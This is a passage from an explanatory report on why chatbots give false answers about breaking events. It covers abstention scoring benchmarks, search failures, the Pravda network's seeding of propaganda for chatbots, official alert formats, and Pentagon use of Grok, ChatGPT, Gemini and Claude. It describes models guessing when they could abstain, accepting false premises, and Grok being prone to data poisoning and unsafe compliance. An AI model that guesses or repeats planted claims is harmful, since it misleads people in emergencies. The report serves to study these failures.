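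The Nature version also describes the rule another way, in which abstaining earns *t* points and a wrong answer earns none. This leads to the same decisions but shows more clearly that *t* is the value of "I don't know" as a fraction of the value of a right answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) similarly treats the threshold as the usefulness of the system's fallback, which for the resident waiting in the car park is probably the sheriff's page.

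The American SAT used to penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want testers of language models to do the same and to state the penalty in each question. They want this done in the mainstream benchmarks because special tests for false answers rarely appear on the leaderboards.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

The largest models partly follow a scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions along with the rule. All four abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

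Smaller models may hardly respond to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at *t* = 0.75. With that instruction in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point. Without the instruction, some versions declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same.

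Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. A model can therefore abstain often because of the prompt's wording, in which case its high abstention rate is weak evidence of caution.

Prompt wording also affects whether larger models abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the confidence threshold reached 80%. With 13 of the 20 paraphrases tested, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. Even GPT-4o was erratic. According to Moon, it abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

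More reasoning, the extra text a model generates before its answer, doesn't reliably help either. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models tended to be worse at abstaining than the ordinary versions of the same models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on pictures paired with instructions for a robot. When an instruction could refer to more than one object, the models abstained only 2.6% of the time, and GPT 5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning levels. "My town" is ambiguous in a similar way, though robot instructions are very different from emergency questions.

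### Scores on a test that penalises wrong answers

The most recent evidence comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. When the benchmark began in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first with 44. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores.

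| Model | Results from | Net score | Right | Wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 13 | 56% | about 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 20 | 57% | about 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | New version, autumn 2026 | 46 | 68% | about 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | New version, autumn 2026 | 54 | about 59% (calculated) | about 5% |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gets only slightly more questions right than Gemini 3 Pro did, on a harder set, but gives roughly one-eighth as many wrong answers. Most of the improvement seems to have come from abstaining at the right times. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate is approximate because its accuracy comes from a later copy of the results than its net score.

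Which of the new models is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but it also gives more wrong answers when it could have abstained. At a penalty of 9, Carbon would score between 15 and 20, whereas Fable 5.1 would fall to about −130. This comparison is a little unfair, because either model might have abstained more often if the testers had announced that penalty.

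Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model fails to get right, this is the share it answers wrongly rather than partially or not at all. The rate can mislead on its own, because a model that never answers would score 0%. The lowest rate in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model too small to have known many of the answers.

The company's main leaderboard now gives models some credit for avoiding wrong answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, this makes up 5% of a model's overall score, and accuracy on the same questions makes up 10%. This is a modest version of the reform Kalai and colleagues asked for, since accuracy still counts twice as much.

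None of these questions are about breaking events, and the models answer them without searching the web. Carbon's 5% is therefore weak evidence of how often it would give a false answer about an evacuation order.

### Why breaking events strain the remedy

The penalty works only if the model has a good estimate of its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the rule creates an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows this probability.

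A useful system needs to be less confident in the answers it gets wrong, and good calibration on average doesn't guarantee this. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that a model can get a perfect calibration score by attaching its average accuracy to every answer. Chatbot B in the invented table earlier does this, with 90% confidence in every answer. A confidence threshold of 85% would let through all its errors, and raising the threshold to 95% would block every answer.

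A company can tune a model's confidence on old questions with known answers, but the tuning may not carry over to new ones. Moon tried a filter outside the model that estimated each answer's chance of being right and withheld answers below a threshold. After tuning on one set of trivia questions, the filter did worse on a second set at *t* = 0.75 than simply giving the model the option to answer "I abstain". Questions about a wildfire would differ from the tuning questions far more than the second trivia set did.

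When the chatbot has found a page, its confidence also has to fall as the page ages. Suppose it finds the sheriff's 5:30 notice lifting the order for the east side. Assume a 98% chance that the notice was right when posted and the model read it correctly, and a 10% chance each hour that the sheriff changes the order. By 7:10 the chance that the notice still holds is 0.98 × 0.9^(5/3), or about 82%. With a threshold of *t* = 0.9, the chatbot should have stopped relying on the notice after 48 minutes. With *t* = 0.75, it would still answer, wrongly, that the east side is open.

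These numbers are invented, and the hourly chance of a change is the hardest to know. If it were 30%, as it might be when the wind is turning, the notice would be usable for only 14 minutes. A page about passport fees may stay correct for a year. The sheriff's page doesn't give the hourly chance of a change, and the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues with outdated medical guidance suggests that a model may not consider how old its information is at all.

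Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their theory. They judge an answer only by the prompt and the response, so the theory can't account for facts missing from both, such as which town the resident means.

### Objections to the theory

The mathematics applies to a model after its first stage of training, but the public uses chatbots that have been trained much further. Kalai and colleagues showed that most benchmarks reward guessing, but they did not train the same model for different leaderboards and compare the results. Other pressures could matter as much as leaderboards. For example, the fall in refusals that NewsGuard found probably reflects companies' wish for their products to answer more questions.

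Human raters' preferences are another possible cause. Companies train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) explains in its review of competing theories. These preferences may explain better than benchmark scoring does why chatbots accept false premises.

Some researchers also think false answers are unavoidable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits make some fabrication inevitable, and that bad scoring adds more. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise say "I don't know". Such a system would never fabricate, but it would be much less useful than ChatGPT. The two sides disagree partly about whether declining to answer counts as a failure.

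Some experimental evidence supports the claim that incentives matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The improvement from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon is consistent with this, though Google may have achieved it by other means. These results suggest that companies can reduce guessing before the benchmarks change.

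### The cost of caution

A more cautious model usually gives fewer right answers. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard in which a model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy. The loss can be large. Moon's small models were right on 35% to 61% of questions when they had to answer, so when they abstained on 91%, they probably withheld a right answer to at least a quarter of all questions.

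In an emergency, the harm from not answering depends on what else the user can do. If the sheriff's page is one tap away, "I don't know, check the sheriff's page" delays the user by a few seconds. During the tsunami warning, Hawaii's emergency website appeared to be down for about an hour, and a chatbot that declined every question would have been useless to someone with no other source. The confidence threshold for answering should be lower in that case, although the right level for a particular official task needs separate work.

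A single threshold also treats all wrong answers alike. If the chatbot wrongly says that the order is still in force, the resident spends longer in the car park. If it wrongly says that the order is over, the resident may drive into the fire. The chatbot should therefore need much more confidence to say that the order is over than to say that it is still in force. Kalai and colleagues accept that their rule ignores such differences, which they consider impractical to build into a general benchmark.

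Testers need to count both false answers and needless abstentions, or a model could do well by refusing every question. AbstentionBench, described in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), therefore mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) goes further by asking the same multiple-choice question with and without the right option, which separates the two kinds of failure.

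A chatbot can often give a less precise answer instead of a firm one or a refusal. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model should give the most useful response that meets the confidence threshold, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of an exact date. At 7:10, the chatbot could give the resident a true answer that includes a reason to check before driving home: "The sheriff ordered the whole town to evacuate at 2:10 and lifted the order east of the highway at 5:30. I found nothing later, but the order may have changed since then, so check the sheriff's page before you go back."

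## Why does searching the web not remove the errors?

Chatbots do far better on news with search than without it, but most of their errors in the Stanford-led test began at the search stage. When the resident in the car park asked about the evacuation order at 7:10, the sheriff's notice reimposing it had been online for five minutes. A chatbot that searched and reported finding nothing later than 5:30 would have described its search accurately and still missed that notice.

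### The first hours of an event

At 2:10 the evacuation order is only in an alert on people's phones and perhaps a line on the sheriff's page. Nobody has written an article yet, so a search for the town's name and "evacuation" returns older pages, such as a report on a previous fire or the town's advice on packing a bag. Suzgun and colleagues saw something similar with small news stories. On Russian questions, for example, chatbots often found a different story about the same person or subject and answered from that.

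By 2:30 residents are posting what they have seen or heard, and some of it is wrong. These posts, and the hasty articles based on them, are among the first things a search tool can find. Beaty cites a 2018 MIT study of Twitter in which false news reached people up to six times faster than accurate reports, though the study measured how people shared news, not the order in which search engines pick up pages.

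A search engine can return a page only after a program called a crawler has visited it, and some sites are much easier to crawl than others. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers train on. A pro-Kremlin network's English site gave crawlers a directory of its articles. A pro-China network's pages showed their text only after a browser ran a script. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it stored those pages without their text. A similar crawler could also miss a county's evacuation zones if the county shows them on an interactive map.

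At 5:30 the sheriff lifts the order for the east side, and his staff replace the wording on the page, which may not show that it has changed. Newspaper articles quoting the 2:10 order stay online. At 7:05 the staff overwrite the page again. A chatbot working from a copy saved at 5:45 would still report that the order had been lifted, and would link to a page that now carries the opposite notice. The resident could discover the mistake by clicking the link, but has no particular reason to.

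Time stamps are of limited help. A television station may add a paragraph to its afternoon story at 6:50 and give the whole article a new time, which makes the outdated text underneath look current. Suzgun and colleagues found that models confused the date of an event with the date of publication, and the date of a decree with that of the vote before it. Models also answered at the wrong scale, such as giving a figure for crude oil imports when asked about all imports. In a fire, a model making the same mistake would apply one town's notice to the whole county, or a county-wide notice to only one town.

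### How a model combines pages that disagree

Suppose the 7:10 search returns a newspaper article about the 2:10 order, two articles about the 5:30 change, and a 7:08 post in which a resident says deputies are turning cars back. The way a model writes its answer doesn't guarantee that it will favor the newest or most official page, although training and instructions can make that more likely. The only up-to-date evidence here is the resident's anonymous post, which a careful reader might also discount.

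A model may also disregard the search results and rely on its own reasoning. This caused 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors in the test by Suzgun and colleagues, but less than 10% of every other model's.

Citations don't solve the problem, because a chatbot can attach a link to a sentence that the linked page doesn't support. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 84.7%, yet Gemini 3 Pro was right more often. Suzgun and colleagues found no significant correlation between citing and accuracy, though six models are too few to rule one out. To check a citation, the resident has to open the page and find the relevant sentence, which takes about as long as going straight to the sheriff's page.

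### When the question steers the search

A mistake in the user's question can end up in the chatbot's search query. Suzgun and colleagues think models often accept the user's version of events and then look for material that fits it. They altered one question to ask what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported 53%, but the figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform. A model that found the right article and matched only the number would choose 53% and wrongly confirm the Heritage Foundation as the source.

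Questions about events that never happened are even harder, because often the only people who have written about them are those who made them up or believed them. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard reports asking ten chatbots, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine. Newspapers rarely report that something has not been banned, and the question's wording closely matched the headlines of false stories. Six of the chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

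A milder form of this problem could occur if the resident asked why the sheriff had lifted the order for the west side. The search would return many genuine pages about the order being lifted, but they would all be about the east side.

### Why news reports can't identify a video

News of a real strike would have seemed to confirm Grok's mistake about the Khartoum footage. DFRLab found the same pattern in the 2025 Israel-Iran war. In some replies about the AI-generated airport video, Grok attributed the damage to a real missile attack on Ben Gurion airport on 4 May. Grok also repeatedly accepted an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv as real, relying on up-to-date reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN.

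Those reports were evidence about the war, but they did little to show whether the video was genuine. A real strike makes it more likely that somebody will film the damage, but also that somebody will post an old or fake clip and claim it shows the damage.

Checking where the video came from can separate them. An investigator takes still frames from the clip and searches for earlier copies. A copy that predates the attack proves that the clip doesn't show it, as happened with the Khartoum footage. Neither a newly made fake nor genuine new footage has an earlier copy, so the investigator then has to match buildings and landmarks to a known place, as a reporter did with the school in Minab. Cameras and software can also embed a digital signature recording when an image was captured, edited or generated, but Beaty says social media platforms have made little use of this. A chatbot that can do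 none of these things should say it can't tell what the video shows.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Some people also try to mislead chatbots. The Pravda network is a group of websites, about 150 of them in early 2025, that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts. NewsGuard cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them, and one of the English sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project suspected that the articles were meant for machines, and its researchers called this tactic "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

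NewsGuard tested this in March 2025 with 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to ten chatbots using its three usual types of prompt (neutral, leading and malicious). Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. NewsGuard counted an answer as repeating the claim even if it also urged caution.

The well-known 33% figure doesn't show that the Pravda network caused the errors. Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to a false Pravda story, so at least 95 of the 151 had no such link. Many of those links could be missing because two of the chatbots never cite sources. But the network copies its claims from elsewhere, so a chatbot could also have found them there.

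Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. On 22 April 2025 they ran their own test with 13 yes-or-no questions. Five came from NewsGuard's report. Three concerned widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The other five were about details that appeared only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, collecting 416 answers.

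Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 (8%), but only four of those used them to support the claim. None of the 34 came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda mainly because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable coverage is scarce, and not because the network has successfully groomed them. Their study also shows that chatbots can combine sources badly. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting the claim, about a third treated its stories as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

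The two tests differed in ways that could explain their different results. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that he did, whereas Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" NewsGuard also designed a third of its prompts to produce misinformation. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test several weeks after NewsGuard's report, so companies may have blocked some of the sites by then.

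The data-void explanation fits the Pravda citations better than it fits the false answers. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited a Pravda site, so either something else must have caused those errors or it used the sites without citing them. Seeding and data voids can also occur together, since a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some gaps before any newspaper does. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps but doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

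### What newer tests found

The 2026 results vary as widely as the earlier ones, and again much depends on the questions. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found chatbots citing Pravda in only 2 of 30 queries. When NewsGuard tested five Pravda claims in January, chatbots repeated them in half the cases, according to Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA*.

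Pplware also describes a France 24 test using a false story that a Danish student had died in an attack on a flight school in Ukraine. Microsoft's Copilot correctly rejected the story in English and French but confirmed it in Danish, Finnish and Slovenian. Five claims and one rumour are very small samples, but gaps in coverage are probably larger in languages with fewer newspapers and fact-checkers.

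Demos, the think tank that tested chatbots on the Scottish election, analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by another Russian group, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), 52% of the answers refuted the claims and about one in six supported or amplified them. Another 31% used the claims without mentioning their source.

The highest rate comes from a test that targeted data voids, which are topics with little reliable coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71% of its 128. Contested claims are not always false, so these figures are not error rates. But they support the view that chatbots are most vulnerable where reliable coverage is missing, and they show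 that claims from propaganda sites do reach chatbots' answers on such topics.

The Global Disinformation Index suggests a regularly updated list of sites for chatbots to exclude. This would help, but NewsGuard points out that the Pravda network keeps adding domains and the same claims appear on sites outside it. Some of the claims also reach more respectable pages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, though nearly four-fifths of the links were on Russian and Ukrainian pages.

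A blocked site can still influence a model through its training text. DFRLab found about 40,000 English Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Those pages are a tiny share of the archive, which adds roughly two billion items a month, and nobody has shown that a model learned from them. DFRLab tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training cutoff of December 2023 came before the Pravda network published most of its articles. The model reproduced an article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word, but nothing from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so false pages in the archive don't always end up in a model's memory.

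In emergencies, search matters more than training as a route for false information, because the training text predates the event. Whether anyone planted the false pages matters less, because every breaking event, including the wildfire at 2:10, starts as a data void. A rumour spread in good faith can fill that void as easily as propaganda can.

### Answering from official alerts

A chatbot could avoid most of these problems by not searching the open web for warnings at all. Many weather services and emergency agencies send alerts in a standard format called the Common Alerting Protocol, or CAP. A CAP message has labelled fields that ordinary software can read without a language model. If the sheriff used it, his three messages might look like this:

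| Field | 2:10 p.m. | 5:30 p.m. | 7:05 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Actual | Actual | Actual |
| Message type | Alert | Update | Update |
| Replaces | Nothing | The 2:10 message | The 5:30 message |
| Area under the order | Whole town | West of the highway | Whole town |
| Expires | 2:10 a.m. | 5:30 a.m. | 7:05 a.m. |

The status field separates real alerts from tests and exercises. An "Update" message replaces the earlier messages it lists, and a "Cancel" message withdraws the ones it lists. The area can be a shape defined by map coordinates, so software can check whether an address lies inside it.

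At 7:10 the program discards the 2:10 and 5:30 messages because later ones have replaced them. It then checks that the 7:05 message has not expired and that the resident's address is inside its area. These steps show that the order is in force, and the model only has to put this into a sentence with the time of issue. At 6 p.m. the same steps would have shown that no order covered the east side. During the tsunami alert of July 2025, a working lookup would have shown that the warning was still in force when Grok said the center had cancelled it.

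This argument is based on how the format works, because no published trial seems to have compared such a system with ordinary web search during a real emergency. Even with warnings, the lookup could mislead people. The danger may outlast a message's expiry time, which applies only to the information in the message, so an expired message isn't an all-clear. The sheriff might also lift the order on social media without sending a CAP message, and people relying on the lookup would then stay away from home unnecessarily. Beaty wants authorities to announce the all-clear as deliberately as the original warning, which would help with both problems.

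The software also needs a fixed list of official senders, because models are poor at recognising them. DFRLab found that Grok called an X account named Daily Iran Military "the official account of Iran's military" in one reply and denied that it was official in another. Digital signatures can confirm who sent a message, but not that the message is true. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile alert and took 38 minutes to correct it, and even software that retrieved official alerts perfectly would have repeated the error until then.

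Even when a search finds the correct evacuation order, the model can mislead a resident by leaving out a qualifier such as "west of the highway" or by answering a different question. A resident who asks "Can I go home?" needs to know whether the road is open as well as what the order says. The safest design would show the official text next to the model's sentence, so that the resident can see any qualifier the model has dropped.

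### Questions that alerts can't answer

The sheriff's message settles whether an evacuation order is in force, because he issues the order, but a death toll isn't correct just because he announces it. The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) has fields for the urgency, severity and certainty of a hazard, but no standard field for how many people have died, what caused the disaster or who carried out an attack. Many of the false answers about the Texas floods and the Kirk killing were about these questions.

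Limiting a chatbot to official statements would not solve this, because they may take days to appear and each government in a war has reasons to distort the facts. Beaty notes that official channels have posted AI-generated misinformation in recent conflicts, sometimes deliberately. A chatbot can do little better on casualties and causes than report who gave each figure or explanation and when, or say that nobody has established the answer.

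An alert feed also contains nothing about an event until an authority reports it. For 78 minutes after the earthquake off Kamchatka, a lookup would have found no tsunami warning for Hawaii. A chatbot could correctly have told someone on a beach there that no warning was in force as of 2 p.m., but it would have been wrong to say the beach was safe.

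## Which chatbots do governments and armed forces use, and do the public failures carry over?

The US Defense Department gives its staff versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbots that made most of the public errors described so far. The official versions may have different instructions and draw on different documents, so they may not make the same mistakes. But the companies build the official and public versions from related models, so some of the weaknesses could well remain.

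### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a Pentagon platform where members of the armed forces, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial language models for their work. The Pentagon unveiled it in December 2025 for more than 3 million people, with Google's Gemini for Government as the first product (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, which the Pentagon lists as Starshield AI, followed on 31 August 2026.

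At the launch on 9 December, a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on work computers, and some staff had never heard of the project (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Reported use still grew quickly. The platform had 1.5 million reported users in June (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*), almost 1.7 million at the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and more than 2 million in one week by late September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The earlier figures may be running totals, so the growth is hard to measure exactly, and none of the figures measures how many answers were right.

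Most of the work is unclassified and routine. Staff can use ChatGPT Mil for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling out travel forms. The Pentagon expects Grok to help purchasing staff with market research and logisticians with supply chains. Officials have boasted of using the platform to write reports to Congress, where a false figure could do more damage than one on a travel form.

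At least one military tool deals more directly with breaking events. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, described a "Spot Report Agent" that his team built for the White House's World Cup task force with people from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military. It cut reporting time from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, which gave officials more time to coordinate their response to events on the ground, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. MeriTalk doesn't report how often the reports contained a mistake, how much of the 90 seconds was spent on checking, or which model the agent used.

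### What Impact Level 5 certifies

The Pentagon sorts cloud systems into Impact Levels according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil are approved for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified government information. A unit's equipment records might fall into this category. ChatGPT Mil keeps users' data inside the Pentagon's environment, and OpenAI does not train its models on it.

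These rules are about protecting data, so a chatbot could meet them and still give wrong answers. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) likewise describes the months of work before ChatGPT's arrival as "security testing". Security does help accuracy in one respect, because an intruder who altered the stored documents could change the answers. But it doesn't stop a model from misreading an authentic document or answering without one.

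### The agreement on classified systems

The Pentagon approved Grok for classified systems under a separate agreement, six months before Grok reached GenAI.mil. Until that approval, Claude was the only chatbot among its peers approved for classified military systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic worked on those systems with Palantir, a data-analysis company.

Anthropic insisted on contract terms that would stop the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and xAI accepted that condition in an agreement reported on 23 February 2026. OpenAI quickly reached its own deal with the Pentagon (Fortune, 2026). On 27 February, President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude.

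The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In late August a federal judge called the designation and the department's actions "illegal and baseless", Vincent reports, but Claude was not among the products on GenAI.mil at the end of that month.

This dispute was about permitted uses, so the switch from Claude to Grok doesn't show that Grok had done better in a test of accuracy. Gregory Allen, who used to work on the Defense Department's AI strategy, thought Grok was the weaker model and said he did not believe the two were "peers in performance" across everything the department needs, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). That is an informed opinion, but the newspaper gives no test results to support it.

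### Civilian agencies

Civilian employees of the US government can try different models on USAi, a platform run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency. In February 2026 the site displayed xAI's logo but offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that xAI's model, Grok, was missing largely because of safety concerns. The list may have changed since, because at the end of that month Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's model, Claude.

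Outside the United States, OpenAI lists cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's civilian cybersecurity agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Defending computer networks is a different job from telling the public whether a warning is in force. A public chatbot such as Cal Fire's is much closer to the second job.

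| Setting | Models | Reported uses |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil (unclassified) | Gemini from December 2025, ChatGPT and Grok from 31 August 2026 | Planning, personnel, logistics, contracting, reports to Congress |
| Classified US military systems | Claude, which the Pentagon ordered staff to remove in 2026, and Grok under the February 2026 agreement | Intelligence, targeting, planning |
| USAi (US civilian agencies) | Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta in February 2026 | Trying out different models |
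| Staff Sgt. Star (US Army chatbot) | Not named by MeriTalk | Recruitment rules and procedures |

### What the Pentagon's AI chief said about Grok and Iran

One claim about an official chatbot comes from a lawsuit over air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI, alleging that gas turbines powering its data centres lacked the required permits. On 15 June 2026 the US government asked the court to dismiss the case. In an attached sworn statement, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, argued that losing the turbines would harm national security.

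The Justice Department's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) credits Grok with making it possible for US forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours of the war with Iran. It says Grok did this "through" the Maven Smart System (MSS), a Pentagon platform built with Palantir. Stanley himself, as quoted by The Debrief (2026), wrote that "MSS frontier workflows" enabled the strikes, and called this a testament to the efficiency that Grok had made possible.

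The difference matters because Maven does not depend on Grok alone. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven first ran on Claude, AFP reports in The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026). In *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, Olson (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude during the strikes on Iran to make intelligence assessments, identify targets and simulate battles.

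The dates make it even harder to separate Grok's contribution from Claude's. News of xAI's agreement came only five days before the war began on 28 February. The passage in the motion doesn't date the 96 hours, but they were probably early in the war, because 2,000 targets in 96 hours is 500 a day. US forces averaged about 340 a day over the first 38 days, when they hit more than 13,000 targets. If those 96 hours were the opening days, Claude may have contributed as much as Grok, or more.

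Stanley's sentence also omits any measure of accuracy, giving only a number of munitions, a number of targets and a time. To judge accuracy, a reader would need to know how many targets the system identified wrongly, how many of those errors people caught, and how the results compared with earlier planning methods. Stanley could have written the same sentence if the system had misidentified one target in 200, nobody had noticed, and US forces had struck ten wrong places as a result.

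Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes, which is a reason to ask how well the military checked them. Each target may have had more than three minutes of attention, because many officers can review targets at the same time. But the more targets a system proposes, the more reviewers the military needs to keep the same standard. The Debrief quotes the scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett as writing that Central Command had claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour.

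Critics have linked AI to civilian deaths in Iran, but there is so far no public proof that a language model caused any of them. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 March asking whether AI had picked out an Iranian elementary school as a target, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Official Admits Musk AI Tool Grok Was Used*. Stanley named none of the 2,000 targets, according to the same article. A mistaken strike could result from a chatbot's answer, but also from an old map, an image-recognition program or a human decision.

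Stanley swore to his statement, but he wrote it to help protect xAI's power supply, so he had reason to stress how useful Grok was. The statement is still good evidence that the military uses a version of Grok in targeting. Stanley also describes the government's Grok models as "derivatives" of xAI's commercial ones, which shows that the versions are closely related.

### Warnings from inside the government

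Several agencies had raised concerns about Grok before the Pentagon signed the February agreement, according to a detailed Wall Street Journal account that rests largely on unnamed sources. The National Security Agency carried out a classified review of several models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with Claude and others. A GSA team later described Grok's safety failures as part of "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok was too ready to do what users asked when few safeguards were in place.

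Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, led a team that circulated memos questioning whether Grok met government standards. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that he left in February 2026 partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. Johnson referred the reporters to a LinkedIn post in which he praised his team.

Most of these warnings concern security and harmful content. They are indirect evidence about factual errors, because a model that refuses every dangerous request can still get an evacuation order wrong. GigaLaw's *Federal Agency Officials Warn About Safety for Grok Chatbot*, a summary of the same report, does mention worries about reliability as well as safety.

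The warning most relevant to false answers is about data poisoning, in which someone plants false or manipulated material in the data behind a model. People who had reviewed Grok for the government said recent tests showed it was more susceptible to this than other models. If they are right, moving Grok to a closed network would not remove false material it had already learned. Officials also found that Grok was well suited to playing the enemy in war games. Some behaviour that would be a fault in an adviser may be useful there.

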